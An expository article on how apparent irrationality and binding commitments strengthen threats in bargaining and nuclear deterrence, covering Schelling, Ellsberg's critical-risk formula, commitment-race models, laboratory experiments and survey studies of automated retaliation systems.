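# The strategic advantage of apparent irrationality in bargaining and deterrence

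## Why visible rationality can weaken a bargainer

In bargaining and deterrence, apparent irrationality is conduct or reputation that makes an opponent doubt whether a party will do what is best for itself. This doubt can help the party, because an opponent who is certain that it will always choose the less harmful option can try to make surrender that option. The historian Jeffrey Kimball argues in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* that rulers have practised the tactic for as long as there have been rulers, and that theorists came to it late. Those theorists were American strategists around Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force funded, and they took up the subject in the late 1950s. Their practical problem was that opponents know a government threatening all-out nuclear war over a small provocation is also threatening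 its own ruin.

Two economists in that circle, Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, worked out much of the logic. Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for his analysis of conflict and cooperation. Ellsberg, best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, reached many of the same ideas largely on his own.

### The terms

In this literature, a rational party chooses, at each moment, the action with the best expected result by its own consistent preferences. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes rationality as conduct that follows from a conscious calculation of advantages, based on an explicit and consistent set of values. A rational party need not be selfish, calm or wise. A mother who gives her last money to her children may be acting rationally, and a man who keeps changing his mind about what he wants is irrational even if he is calm.

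A bargaining range is the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement. Suppose a boat's owner would accept any price above $8,000, and the only interested buyer would pay up to $12,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but every dollar added to the price moves a dollar from the buyer to the owner.

A bargainer who makes a threat says they will do something the other party dislikes unless it complies, while one who makes a promise says they will do something it likes if it does. The bargainer bears the burden of a threat when it fails and of a promise when it succeeds. Most threats also need to include a promise. As Schelling noted, the threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise of no destruction in return for compliance. An enemy who expects destruction either way has no reason to hold back. Such a promise,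 when believable, is usually called assurance.

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, and compellence uses one to bring an action about. A deterrent threat can stand for years without anyone acting, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and someone to check whether the target has complied. In 1960 Schelling was still asking how the two differed, if at all; he discussed compellence under that name in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

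A threat is credible if the other side believes that the threatener would carry it out if defied. That belief may not match the threatener's real intentions. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling very tentatively distinguishes threats to defend the homeland, which are credible even if unspoken, from threats to fight abroad, which usually take effort to make credible.

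The simplest model of the whole problem is the game of chicken, in which each of two players wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. Schelling's everyday version has two drivers who dispute the right of way. Both want to avoid a collision, each wants to go first, and a collision is often the only thing that either can threaten. With illustrative numbers, where higher is better, the game looks like this:

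| | Driver B gives way | Driver B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A gives way** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: 10 |
| **Driver A goes** | A: 10, B: −10 | A: −100, B: −100 |

Each driver's best move depends on what the other does. A gains by going if B gives way, but does far better to stop if B goes. With these payoffs, A should go only if the chance that B will go is below 10%. A's choice therefore depends almost entirely on what A believes about B, and B's choice depends on A in the same way. Even if both drivers are rational and each knows that the other is, they cannot work out from that alone who will stop.

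### Why the reasonable party gets pushed

Schelling first worked through this kind of indeterminacy for ordinary haggling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he set aside the search for deals that benefit both sides and looked only at the division of the gains, where more for one side means less for the other. He asked what happens when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one.

Schelling argued that any agreement within the bargaining range is better for both parties than none. Whoever insists on a particular point would therefore take less rather than lose the deal, and each side knows this about the other. If the boat's owner holds out for $11,000, the buyer can correctly reply that the owner would accept $9,000. If the buyer holds out for $9,000, the owner can correctly reply that the buyer would pay $11,000. Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place," because at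 every price in the range one party would retreat, and the other knows it.

Two people reach a bargain when one makes a final concession because he thinks the other will not. The price then depends on which of them can convince the other that he won't concede.

Now suppose that the boat and the money are the same, but everyone at the harbour knows the owner as a pig-headed man who has walked away from good offers over trifles. The buyer's argument that the owner would sooner take $9,000 than nothing holds for sensible owners, and this one may not be sensible. The owner's argument against the buyer is as strong as before, because it is still clear that the buyer would pay $11,000 to get the boat. Only the buyer has a known point of retreat, so the price will tend to move towards $12,000.

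A clever buyer could pretend to be obstinate, but Schelling thought a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. His example is a stranger who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because they give the householder reason to doubt that he is weighing the consequences. If his eyes are clear, the householder can see that he would not want to injure himself badly over $10.

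Schelling extended the point from obstinacy to incapacity. A government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that donors would refuse to a government able to help itself. A threat of mutual destruction is useless against an adversary who is too dim to understand it or too weak to control the people he represents. In such cases the other party has to accept the loss or look for another method.

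These examples illustrate a logic, but the essay does not measure how often that logic decides real bargains. Schelling acknowledged that this is hard to find out, partly because an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic by calculation, instinct or accident. The essay is mainly about how a perfectly sane bargainer can give up some of his own freedom of choice, as when a house buyer bets a third party that he will not pay above a certain price.

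### Rationality as a collection of attributes

Four years later Schelling asked what the obstinate and the infirm lack. He described rationality as "a collection of attributes" rather than a single scale from complete rationality to complete irrationality, and wrote that people can depart from it in many directions. Their values may conflict, they may calculate badly, they may fail to receive or send messages, or chance may affect their decisions. A decision may also come from a group whose members want different things and do not act as one. He remarked that Hitler, the French Parliament, the commander of a bomber and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor might all suffer from some kind of irrationality, but by no means the same kind.

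Consistent values are one attribute of rationality that can be a liability, because a threat works by making one outcome worse than another in the target's own ranking. Schelling had heard that inmates of mental hospitals often seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, values that make them harder to discipline and better able to coerce. For example, a patient who threatens to cut a vein in his arm unless the staff let him have his way puts pressure on them to prevent his injury. Schelling admitted that his account was second-hand, and he cites no study of patients, so it is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

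The ability to receive messages is a liability because a threat cannot coerce someone it never reaches. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect ransom from a family he cannot contact. Control over one's property and agents is a liability in the same way. Schelling observed that a man might evade extortion equally well by drugging his brain, getting a court to impound his assets, or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. Only the first looks like madness, but Schelling treated all three as impairments of the same equipment, which for him included a person's hearing aid, the reliability of the mail and the good sense of the person's partners.

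The secret ballot takes away another capacity, the voter's ability to prove how he voted. He therefore cannot show that he obeyed a threat, and anyone who might want to intimidate him knows this, so threatening him is pointless. Being unable to prove his vote makes him safer, though it does not make him irrational.

The missing attributes help a bargainer in different ways. Deafness to threats protects a person from them but does not help him make his own. Indifference to injury also protects him, and it makes his threats to harm both sides easier to believe. The stranger on the porch needs this indifference, while the voter in the booth needs only something like deafness to threats.

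Schelling concluded that it is "not a universal advantage" in conflict to be inalienably and manifestly rational, and that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". Rationality can weaken a party when the party cannot suspend it and the other side can see it. This does not mean that irrational parties generally win. Schelling's claim requires only that such rationality fail to help in some cases, and he said that his own cases were valid in certain circumstances.

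Schelling's work also gives several reasons why apparent irrationality helps only in limited circumstances. Obstinacy and disbelief help a target only if he displays them before the other side has committed itself to a threat. If the display fails to persuade and the threatener goes ahead, both lose. Two obstinate parties can also commit themselves to positions from which neither can retreat, and so miss a bargain that would have suited both. If a threat needs the implied promise that compliance will bring safety, a threatener who seems to have no control over himself may have trouble making that promise believable, however easily people believe the threat. His opponent must also be able to listen and calculate, since madmen and small children, in Schelling's words, can often "not be controlled by threats".

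Consistent with this caution, Kimball found no evidence that any of these civilian strategists advocated a madman strategy in the late 1950s, although they understood and analysed it.

### How much belief a threat needs

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture that Ellsberg gave on 10 March 1959 and RAND later printed, provides a way to work out how much doubt would restore a threat weakened by visible rationality. It reduces coercion to a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish.

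Daniel Ellsberg opened his lecture series with a bank robbery that newspapers had reported the previous December. The mathematician Casselman retells it in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. A grey-haired woman in New York passed a teller a note that demanded money and claimed that her glass held acid and that she had two men in the bank. The teller could see a colourless liquid in the glass, but not whether it was acid or whether she would throw it. He handed over $3,420. Just outside, she dropped the bag on the pavement, and when somebody picked it up and tried to return it, she ran away.

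The teller had to weigh how bad the punishment would be against how likely it was. Write R for his payoff if he resists and nothing happens, C for his payoff if he complies, and P for his payoff if he resists and she punishes him. In any case of extortion R is the best of these and P the worst, with C somewhere between. Let p be the probability that punishment follows resistance. Resisting then has an expected payoff of (1 − p)R + pP, while complying gives C for certain. The victim does at least as well by complying when

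C ≥ (1 − p)R + pP, that is, when p ≥ (R − C)/(R − P).

The fraction on the right is what Ellsberg called the critical risk, the lowest probability of punishment at which giving in is at least as good for the victim as resisting. The numerator is what the victim would lose by complying, and the denominator is what the victim would lose by being punished. The payoffs have to be utilities as defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. These numbers represent a person's preferences among gambles as well as certain outcomes, so it makes sense to average them.

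If R = 0, C = −10 and P = −100, the critical risk is 10/100, or 10%. A victim who puts the chance of punishment at 5% expects to lose 5 by resisting, which is less than the 10 lost by complying, and so should resist. At 15%, the expected loss from resisting is 15, and the victim should comply. Casselman's illustration uses losses of 0, 20 and 100, which gives a critical risk of 20%. The critical risk falls when the demand is smaller or the punishment is worse. In the first example, either halving the demand (C = −5) or doubling the punishment (P = −200) lowers it to 5%.

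A larger threat is not always more effective. Schelling observed that a threat's size does no harm in itself, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, but that a threat can be so large that the victim thinks it too awful to be real and ignores it. With a heavier punishment, the victim doesn't need to believe the threat as strongly to give in, but his belief may fall by even more than that.

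The threatener's own payoffs show why. Suppose he loses 5 if he lets defiance pass and 50 if he punishes:

| | Victim's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Victim complies | −10 | 10 |
| Victim resists, threatener accepts | 0 | −5 |
| Victim resists, threatener punishes | −100 | −50 |

Once the victim has resisted, punishing him will not make the demand succeed. The threatener would lose 50 by punishing and 5 by not punishing, so a rational threatener does not punish. The victim can work this out in advance. If he is sure of the numbers and sure that the threatener acts on them, he puts the chance of punishment at zero, which is well under 10%, and so he resists. The threat fails even though the victim would lose 100 if punished and the threatener is able to punish him. This is what Schelling meant by a threat that its maker has no incentive to carry out, before the event or after.

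The threat would succeed if the victim had even a modest doubt about the threatener's rationality. If the victim sees a 15% chance that the threatener would punish even at a loss to himself, the victim should pay. Visible rationality weakens the threatener because it removes that doubt. This calculation assumes that backing down has no later consequences. If it would lose the threatener 60 in later dealings, because others would hear of it and defy him too, punishing becomes his better choice, and the threat is credible even when he is visibly rational.

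Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the same threshold to the decision whether to launch a nuclear attack first. Here the critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking. A blackmailer wants his victim's critical risk to be low, but in the nuclear case a low critical risk is dangerous because leaders who would rather strike on a modest suspicion might act on the ambiguous signals that any warning system sometimes produces. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station exposed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would add a good deal to an American first strike and hardly anything to retaliation, so Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting and would need less evidence before they struck. He also wanted waiting to look much better than striking to Soviet leaders,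 partly because their conduct might be impulsive or erratic.

A leader who seems capable of anything makes his threats to punish defiance more believable, but he also seems more likely to attack without provocation. If the other side comes to believe that the chance of such an attack exceeds its critical risk, it has a reason to strike first.

### Four ways to make a threat plausible

Ellsberg argued that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out is costly or irrational. He listed four main techniques for overcoming this, and the payoffs above show that each addresses a different part of the problem.

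The threatener can irrevocably bind himself to punish resistance, which removes the option of letting it pass and losing only 5, even if he would later prefer that. Or he can put up a forfeit, something valuable that he loses if he fails to punish. He then keeps both options, but if the forfeit is worth more than 45, he loses more by letting defiance pass than the 50 he loses by punishing. He doesn't have to seem irrational in either case. A victim who understands the arrangement expects punishment because he knows the threatener has no choice left, or trusts him to follow his incentives.

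Ellsberg's third technique is to make the victim unsure of what would be rational. The victim may still think that the threatener calculates perfectly well, but he no longer knows whether the true figures are 5 and 50 or something closer to 50 and 5. A one-in-ten chance of the latter is enough for the threat to work.

The last option is to appear irrational or, as with Hitler in Ellsberg's example, to be irrational. The payoffs stay the same, but the victim can no longer assume that the threatener will act on them. A victim deciding whether to give in may be unable to tell a pretender from someone who is truly irrational. If the victim refuses, the pretender backs down, losing 5 and revealing that he is rational, while the irrational threatener carries out the punishment even though he loses 50 and the victim loses 100.

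## Commitments that remove one's own choices

Someone who feigns irrationality, threatens to punish, and then backs down was bluffing. Another threatener may make a commitment before he states his demand, visibly removing some of his own later choices or attaching a penalty to them. Usually the choice he restricts is the choice to concede. He remains rational, but he now faces different options or consequences.

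In the earlier example of coercion, a threatener lost 5 if he let defiance pass and 50 if he punished it. Suppose such a threatener deposits a bond worth 60 with a stranger, who may keep it if the threatener fails to punish defiance. This is the kind of forfeit Ellsberg described.

| | Loss if he lets defiance pass | Loss if he punishes | What he does when defied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bluffer** | 5 | 50 | Backs down |
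| **Irrational threatener** | 5 | 50 | Punishes, though it costs him more |
| **Threatener with a bond** | 65 | 50 | Punishes, because it costs him less |

If a threatener makes a binding commitment, such as posting a bond they will forfeit if they don't carry out the threat, the victim can check the commitment directly instead of guessing whether the threatener is bluffing or mad.

A bargainer's firmness is harder to judge when he has not removed his own choices. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay twenty, as the seller knows, but who says he is firmly resolved to pay no more than sixteen. If the seller gives in, it is hard to say whether the buyer fooled him, because the buyer himself may not know what he would have done if the seller had refused. Schelling advised bargainers who want such a claim believed to make it true.

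### The house buyer's bet

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. The buyer makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He could also move his business away from the neighbourhood, so that the house really became worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price.

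Without the bet, the buyer would gain $2,000 by buying at $18,000, and the seller could push him to that price. With the bet, the same purchase would cost him $23,000 in all, so he would do better to walk away. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000. A seller who understands this and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price, and the buyer then owes nothing on the bet.

The forfeit has to be large enough to rule out every price above $16,000. If it were only $3,000, the seller could ask for $16,900, and the buyer would still gain $100 by agreeing. The forfeit must be at least $4,000, which is what the buyer gains at a price of $16,000.

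According to Schelling, the buyer succeeds only if the seller has not already bound himself to a higher price and is not angry enough to withhold the house out of spite. The buyer also needs to know roughly what the seller will accept. If the seller's true minimum is $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that both would have accepted at any price between $17,000 and $20,000.

The seller may also be able to undo the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. A third party who cares only about money accepts, and the buyer is again willing to pay up to $20,000. The bet is vulnerable because the forfeit would transfer money rather than destroy it, which leaves all three free to renegotiate. Schelling observed that such a contract mainly shifts the negotiation to somebody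 else, in the hope that he will be harder to reach or less inclined to concede.

A buyer can make it expensive for the seller to buy out the bets by betting with many people, all of whom the seller would have to find and pay. Schelling also imagined firms that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would refuse the seller's offer even when accepting it would be profitable in that one case.

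### Agents, constituents and reputations

Few negotiators can find anyone to take such a bet, and most of Schelling's examples rely on institutions that already exist. A board of directors can authorise a buyer to spend at most $16,000, then go several months without meeting. A seller who knows this gains nothing by arguing, because the buyer cannot agree to a higher price. American negotiators can hold firm in the same way when a law fixes their position and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change it. If they were free to strike the best deal they could, their foreign partners might wait for them to concede.

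Sometimes an agent is useful because he has incentives that his principal lacks. A private motorist who wants a settlement after an accident cannot threaten to sue as effectively as his insurance company, because the company will deal with many more accidents and has a reputation for suing that it needs to protect.

Union leaders can give up some of their own authority. Suppose they want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that a negotiator who brings back much less must be incompetent. The leaders can then no longer accept $1.60 without losing their jobs or control of the members. Management now faces a strike that the leaders cannot prevent, because their own speeches removed their power to do so. Schelling considered this a plausible but unproven purpose of such speeches.

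A bargainer who cannot use a contract or law to commit to a position can still stake a reputation on it. A government can make even small concessions politically damaging to itself by arranging for its critics to call them appeasement. A union that bargains with many employers can say that conceding to one would weaken it against the others, but a company with one plant and one union cannot make the same argument. The reputation at stake may also be with the opponent, if the two sides will meet again. A country may resist a minor attack even when its losses exceed the value of the territory, because it expects the attacker to infer how it would respond to another attack.

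Since a reputation depends on later dealings, a threatener can strengthen his threat by dividing it into parts. In Schelling's example, a foreign aid donor threatens to end all assistance if funds are misused. The recipient may not believe this, because carrying it out would hurt both governments badly. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, the donor can make one cut as proof without doing itself much harm.

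### Visible and hard to reverse

A commitment that the other side cannot see is, in Schelling's phrase, a "needless surrender of flexibility". Flexibility here means the ability to change one's action after learning what the other side has done. A party that gives it up in private risks deadlock with no hope of a concession. Some trucks in Schelling's day carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and the lock. A robber who has not read the sign will threaten the driver anyway, and the driver will be unable to obey.

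A party can use its reputation to commit itself to a demand only if an audience can compare the opening demand with the final settlement. A party without such an audience may insist on secret talks so that the other side cannot use this tactic either. Both parties may prefer secrecy if each fears that they will otherwise commit themselves to incompatible positions.

A visible commitment can still fail if it leaves its maker a way out. Once someone defies a threat, carrying it out hurts both sides, so both have an interest in deciding that the threat does not quite apply. Schelling therefore thought a threat should leave as little as possible to judgement. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. The announcement was not very believable because the agency had not fixed the base amounts,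 so nobody could have checked later whether it had raised or cut a country's aid.

Opponents can look for gaps in a commitment. A union that has publicly demanded a particular wage may accept a lower one if the employer adds benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly figure. If the union bases its demand on productivity, the employer can argue that productivity can be defined in several ways. A negotiator may therefore do well to give the other side an excuse to retreat, since it will be reluctant to do so if everyone would see the retreat as surrender.

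Physical commitments are less open to interpretation. Schelling compared them to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which courts ask who was last able to prevent an accident. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other sees this, only the other can avoid the crash. A small force with no line of retreat has a similar effect, because an attacker knows the troops will have to fight. The tactic leaves the last clear chance to the opponent, so it works only if he can still act on it.

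### When both sides can commit

Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the parties know each other's limits, whoever first attaches the words to a demand wins, and the other takes what is left. This contest to commit first is called a commitment race, and it comes up again in arguments about AI agents.

If the two bargain by letter and the oath binds its writer on signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can accept the other's demand. A party known to be unable to receive mail has an advantage, because the other's letter cannot stop it from signing. The other can then avoid a deadlock only by not signing an oath itself.

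In a simple game that illustrates the value of commitment, two parties divide a pie of 10. Each can stay flexible or commit to accepting nothing less than 8. If both stay flexible, they split the pie equally, and if both commit, they get nothing.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 2, B: 8 |
| **A commits to 8** | A: 8, B: 2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

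This is a game of chicken. If A expects B to stay flexible, A should commit and get 8 rather than 5. If A expects B to commit, A should stay flexible and get 2 rather than nothing. The game has two equilibria (pairs of choices from which neither party would gain by changing alone) in which one side commits and the other stays flexible. As with the two drivers, the payoffs don't determine which side should commit.

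In a third equilibrium, each party commits with probability p. A party that commits gets 8 if the other is flexible and nothing otherwise, an average of 8(1 − p). A party that stays flexible averages 5(1 − p) + 2p, or 5 − 3p. The two averages are equal when p = 0.6, so if each side commits 60% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Both commit, and the deal fails, in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of cases. Each party averages 3.2, less than the 5 it would get if neither could commit.

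Real commitments sometimes give way, and one might expect this to make deadlock less of a danger. Suppose that an attempted commitment holds only half the time, independently for each party, and that the parties split the pie equally if neither holds. When both attempt, there are four equally likely results for A, namely 0, 8, 2 and 5, which average 3.75. The other averages follow in the same way:

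| | B makes no attempt | B attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no attempt** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 3.5, B: 6.5 |
| **A attempts to commit** | A: 6.5, B: 3.5 | A: 3.75, B: 3.75 |

A does better by attempting to commit, whether B makes no attempt (6.5 rather than 5) or also attempts (3.75 rather than 3.5). The same is true for B, so both attempt, even if neither is reckless or misinformed. As a result, 25% of deals fail and each party gets 3.75, when each would have got 5 if neither had tried. Chicken has turned into a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

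Whether a party should attempt a commitment depends on how reliable commitments are and how much it demands. Let q be the chance that an attempt holds and x the share demanded, out of 10. If the rival attempts a commitment, attempting one is better than waiting whenever q is below (x − 5)/5. For a demand of 8 that limit is 60%, and above it a party that expects its rival to attempt one does better to wait. For a demand of the whole pie the limit is 100%, because a party that waits gets nothing if the rival's commitment holds.

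Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, analysed a more general game, in which the parties choose their own demands and attempting a commitment slightly reduces a party's payoff. They repeatedly eliminated every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. When commitments never fail, three outcomes survive: one party takes the entire surplus, the other does, or there is a high probability of conflict. When each attempt succeeds with a probability q below one, the only surviving outcome is that both parties demand everything, since a larger demand is no less likely to hold than a modest one, and conflict occurs with probability q². If attempts succeed 90% of the time, 81% of deals fail. A party that expects its rival to commit has good reason to yield when commitments are perfectly reliable, but a small chance of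 failure gives it reason to attempt its own commitment in the hope that only the rival's fails.

An older explanation attributes deadlock to the cost of backing down. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of it in 1982, which Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) describes and extends. Two players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player privately learns her own cost of retreating, then either sticks to her demand or accepts the other's offer. In the simplest case, that cost is either zero or more than the whole pie. Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium includes some risk of it when high costs are unlikely. In that case, a player who demands more than half can probably retreat at no cost, and if she can't, her opponent probably can. Both players therefore have an incentive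 to demand more than half, and occasionally neither can retreat.

How far this gloomy result extends depends on whether players can choose to hold firm. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, chance determines whether an attempted commitment holds. Dutta instead let the players decide whether to stick to their demands, allowed the penalty for backing down to take any value over a continuous range, and assumed that both sides learn the penalties almost exactly before they decide. Under these assumptions, a greedy demand weakens the player who makes it. Suppose the opponent faces a penalty of 3 for backing down. If the demand is for 8 out of 10, backing down would get him only 2, so he holds out. If the demand is for 6, he would get 4, so he gives in. No player can gain by demanding all 10, because an opponent who would get nothing has no reason to accept even a small penalty for conceding.

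In this version, disagreement disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost. It also disappears if their costs are independent and tend to be high, meaning that each cost is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be if all values were equally likely. Dutta's example is a dispute over an Indian anti-corruption bill. The campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands before either could know how the public would react. Hazare then attracted so much support that retreating would have ruined his credibility. Rallies and opinion polls showed both sides that the government had less to lose by retreating, and it backed down.

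Parties with incompatible commitments can also reach agreement by waiting. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, studied commitments that last for a while and then lapse at random. The parties begin with incompatible demands and agree when one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, likewise found either immediate agreement or a delay that ends in a costly concession. In both models the parties lose time, whereas in the one-shot games they lose the deal itself. According to Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, outcomes approach the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from agreement, as the power to commit shrinks towards zero.

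### Commitment in the laboratory

All these models assume that a party facing a firm demand will take whatever is left, however little. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested this with 288 students in Jena, who each played 16 rounds with a new partner every time. A responder fixed the smallest share she would accept, and a proposer then suggested how to divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing.

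In the ordinary version of the game, the proposer did not know the responder's minimum, and self-interested players should leave the proposer with everything. In a second version, the responder announced a binding minimum beforehand. She should then have demanded €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 he would get anyway, but no responder did this. Across this version and a third, in which both players could commit at the same time, responders' commitments averaged about €6.45. They clustered around an equal split and were much milder than the demands proposers made in the ordinary game, where the proposer held the equivalent advantage.

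By the late rounds, nearly every pair reached agreement in both versions with commitment, while costly rejections continued in the ordinary game. When both players could commit, proposers also tended to bind themselves to half, although by Chlaß and Miettinen's analysis they had nothing to gain from committing. Two demands for half are compatible, so these commitments did not prevent agreement.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the pattern best. Responders may be careful because a proposer who faces a demand for €9 can punish it at a cost of €1, and one who faces a demand for €10 can punish it at no cost. Schelling mentioned his angry seller only as an exception, but such people may be common enough to keep demands down. The experiment does not test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction for unreliable commitments, because every commitment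 in it was certain to hold.

Earlier laboratory work that Chlaß and Miettinen summarise gives the tactic more support. In a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, parties did better when they bargained through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that proposers conceded more to responders whose commitments were too costly to revoke. However, the responders did not adjust their own commitments when they learned what the proposer had committed to, although anyone worried about deadlock should have.

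### Handing the decision to a machine

A bargainer who demands $16,000 only has to commit to a rule about his own conduct, whereas one who makes a threat has to commit to a conditional rule, to punish the other side if it defies him and refrain if it complies. That rule must still bind him once punishment has become pointless. This is extremely difficult in nuclear strategy, because whoever gave the order to retaliate would probably bring about the destruction of his own country.

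The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, that partly took the order to launch out of its leaders' hands. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. It may still be active in some form.

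Dead Hand was therefore only semi-automatic, with a human making the final decision. It was also meant for retaliation if an attack killed everyone able to order a response, and it did not threaten nuclear war over a lesser offence. In principle, a fully automatic system could make that kind of threat too, and Schwartz and Horowitz argue that it would make such threats more credible. A computer does not take into account that a launch would be ruinous unless it is programmed to. After a high alert or a public threat, a person must still decide whether to act, and the other side can doubt that he will.

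Three experiments in Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance, tested the idea. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept the final decision. In the other, he had announced that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his orders.

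| Study | Respondents | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | Support for striking anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (September 2023) | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly lower with automation |
| **2** (February 2024) | About 1,060 members of the public | Significantly higher with automation | Lower, but not significantly |
| **3** (October 2024) | 117 Members of Parliament | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

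The first study's results come closest to what the theory predicts. Automating Russia's threat made respondents more convinced that Russia would carry it out and more reluctant to defy it. The share who strongly opposed a strike rose from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported one, so the automated threat failed to deter many respondents.

In their second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence telling respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They thought the wording might have exaggerated the effect, since a real system might well include an override. The effect on belief remained, but the effect on support for a strike was no longer statistically significant. A possible override is the kind of loophole that Schelling said would weaken a commitment. But the two studies cannot show that the wording caused the change, because the difference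 between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be due to chance.

The results for the Members of Parliament are harder to explain. Each MP read both versions, in random order, which makes a difference easier to detect in a small sample. They were less willing to defy the automated threat (p ≈ 0.02), yet they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Automation was supposed to deter by raising that estimate. Under Ellsberg's formula, a victim's choice should change only if the payoffs or the estimated probability of punishment change. To explain this after the fact, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for the automated threat because it was unfamiliar, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

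In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO held back, by more than 13 points, about as much as it raised their estimate of the chance of a launch if NATO attacked. A rational defender should respond to the gap between the two risks, so if they rise equally he has no more reason to comply than before. Schwartz and Horowitz think that the fear of an accident could encourage people to back down. That would make sense if backing down ended the crisis and led Russia to switch the system off, but a threatener who has truly given up control cannot easily promise this. The MPs did not think automation made accidents more likely.

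A government that gives up control over retaliation also gives up the chance to catch a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. A system that nobody could override would be more convincing to an opponent, but no officer could stop it from acting on a false report.

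The usual limits of surveys are especially serious here, because no respondent faced a nuclear attack and an MP answering a questionnaire is in a very different position from a cabinet deciding on war with its allies and generals. Respondents were also told that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin's order was genuine and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Real commitments often fail at this point, since a government using the tactic would have to prove these things to an enemy with good reason to doubt them. In all three studies only Russia had automated its threat, so they did not test the case in which two parties both commit to 8 out of 10 and both get nothing.

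## Threats that leave the outcome partly to chance

An automated launch system is meant to make retaliation certain. A less drastic threat is to start a process that might end in disaster if the other side holds out. The opponent then cannot forecast the outcome, and writers on strategy often call such conduct unpredictable. They also use the word for a poker player who sometimes bets heavily on a bad hand so that nobody can read his cards from his bets, and for a government that refuses to say whether it would defend a friendly country. Schelling discussed all three in *The Strategy of Conflict* and was most sceptical of deliberate vagueness.

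### Randomising a move and randomising a threat

The poker player is in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose one player hides a coin in either hand and another wins it by guessing which. If the first player chooses his right hand 70% of the time, an opponent who notices can always guess the right hand and win 70% of the coins. Choosing at random with equal odds removes any such habit, including those he doesn't know he has, so no opponent can expect to win more than half.

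Someone who makes a threat usually wants to be predictable, because the threat works only if the other side foresees what will happen if it defies the threat. The same person can still want to be unpredictable in other ways. In Schelling's example, a government fighting a limited war wants the enemy to know which limits it will observe, but randomises its air sorties within them.

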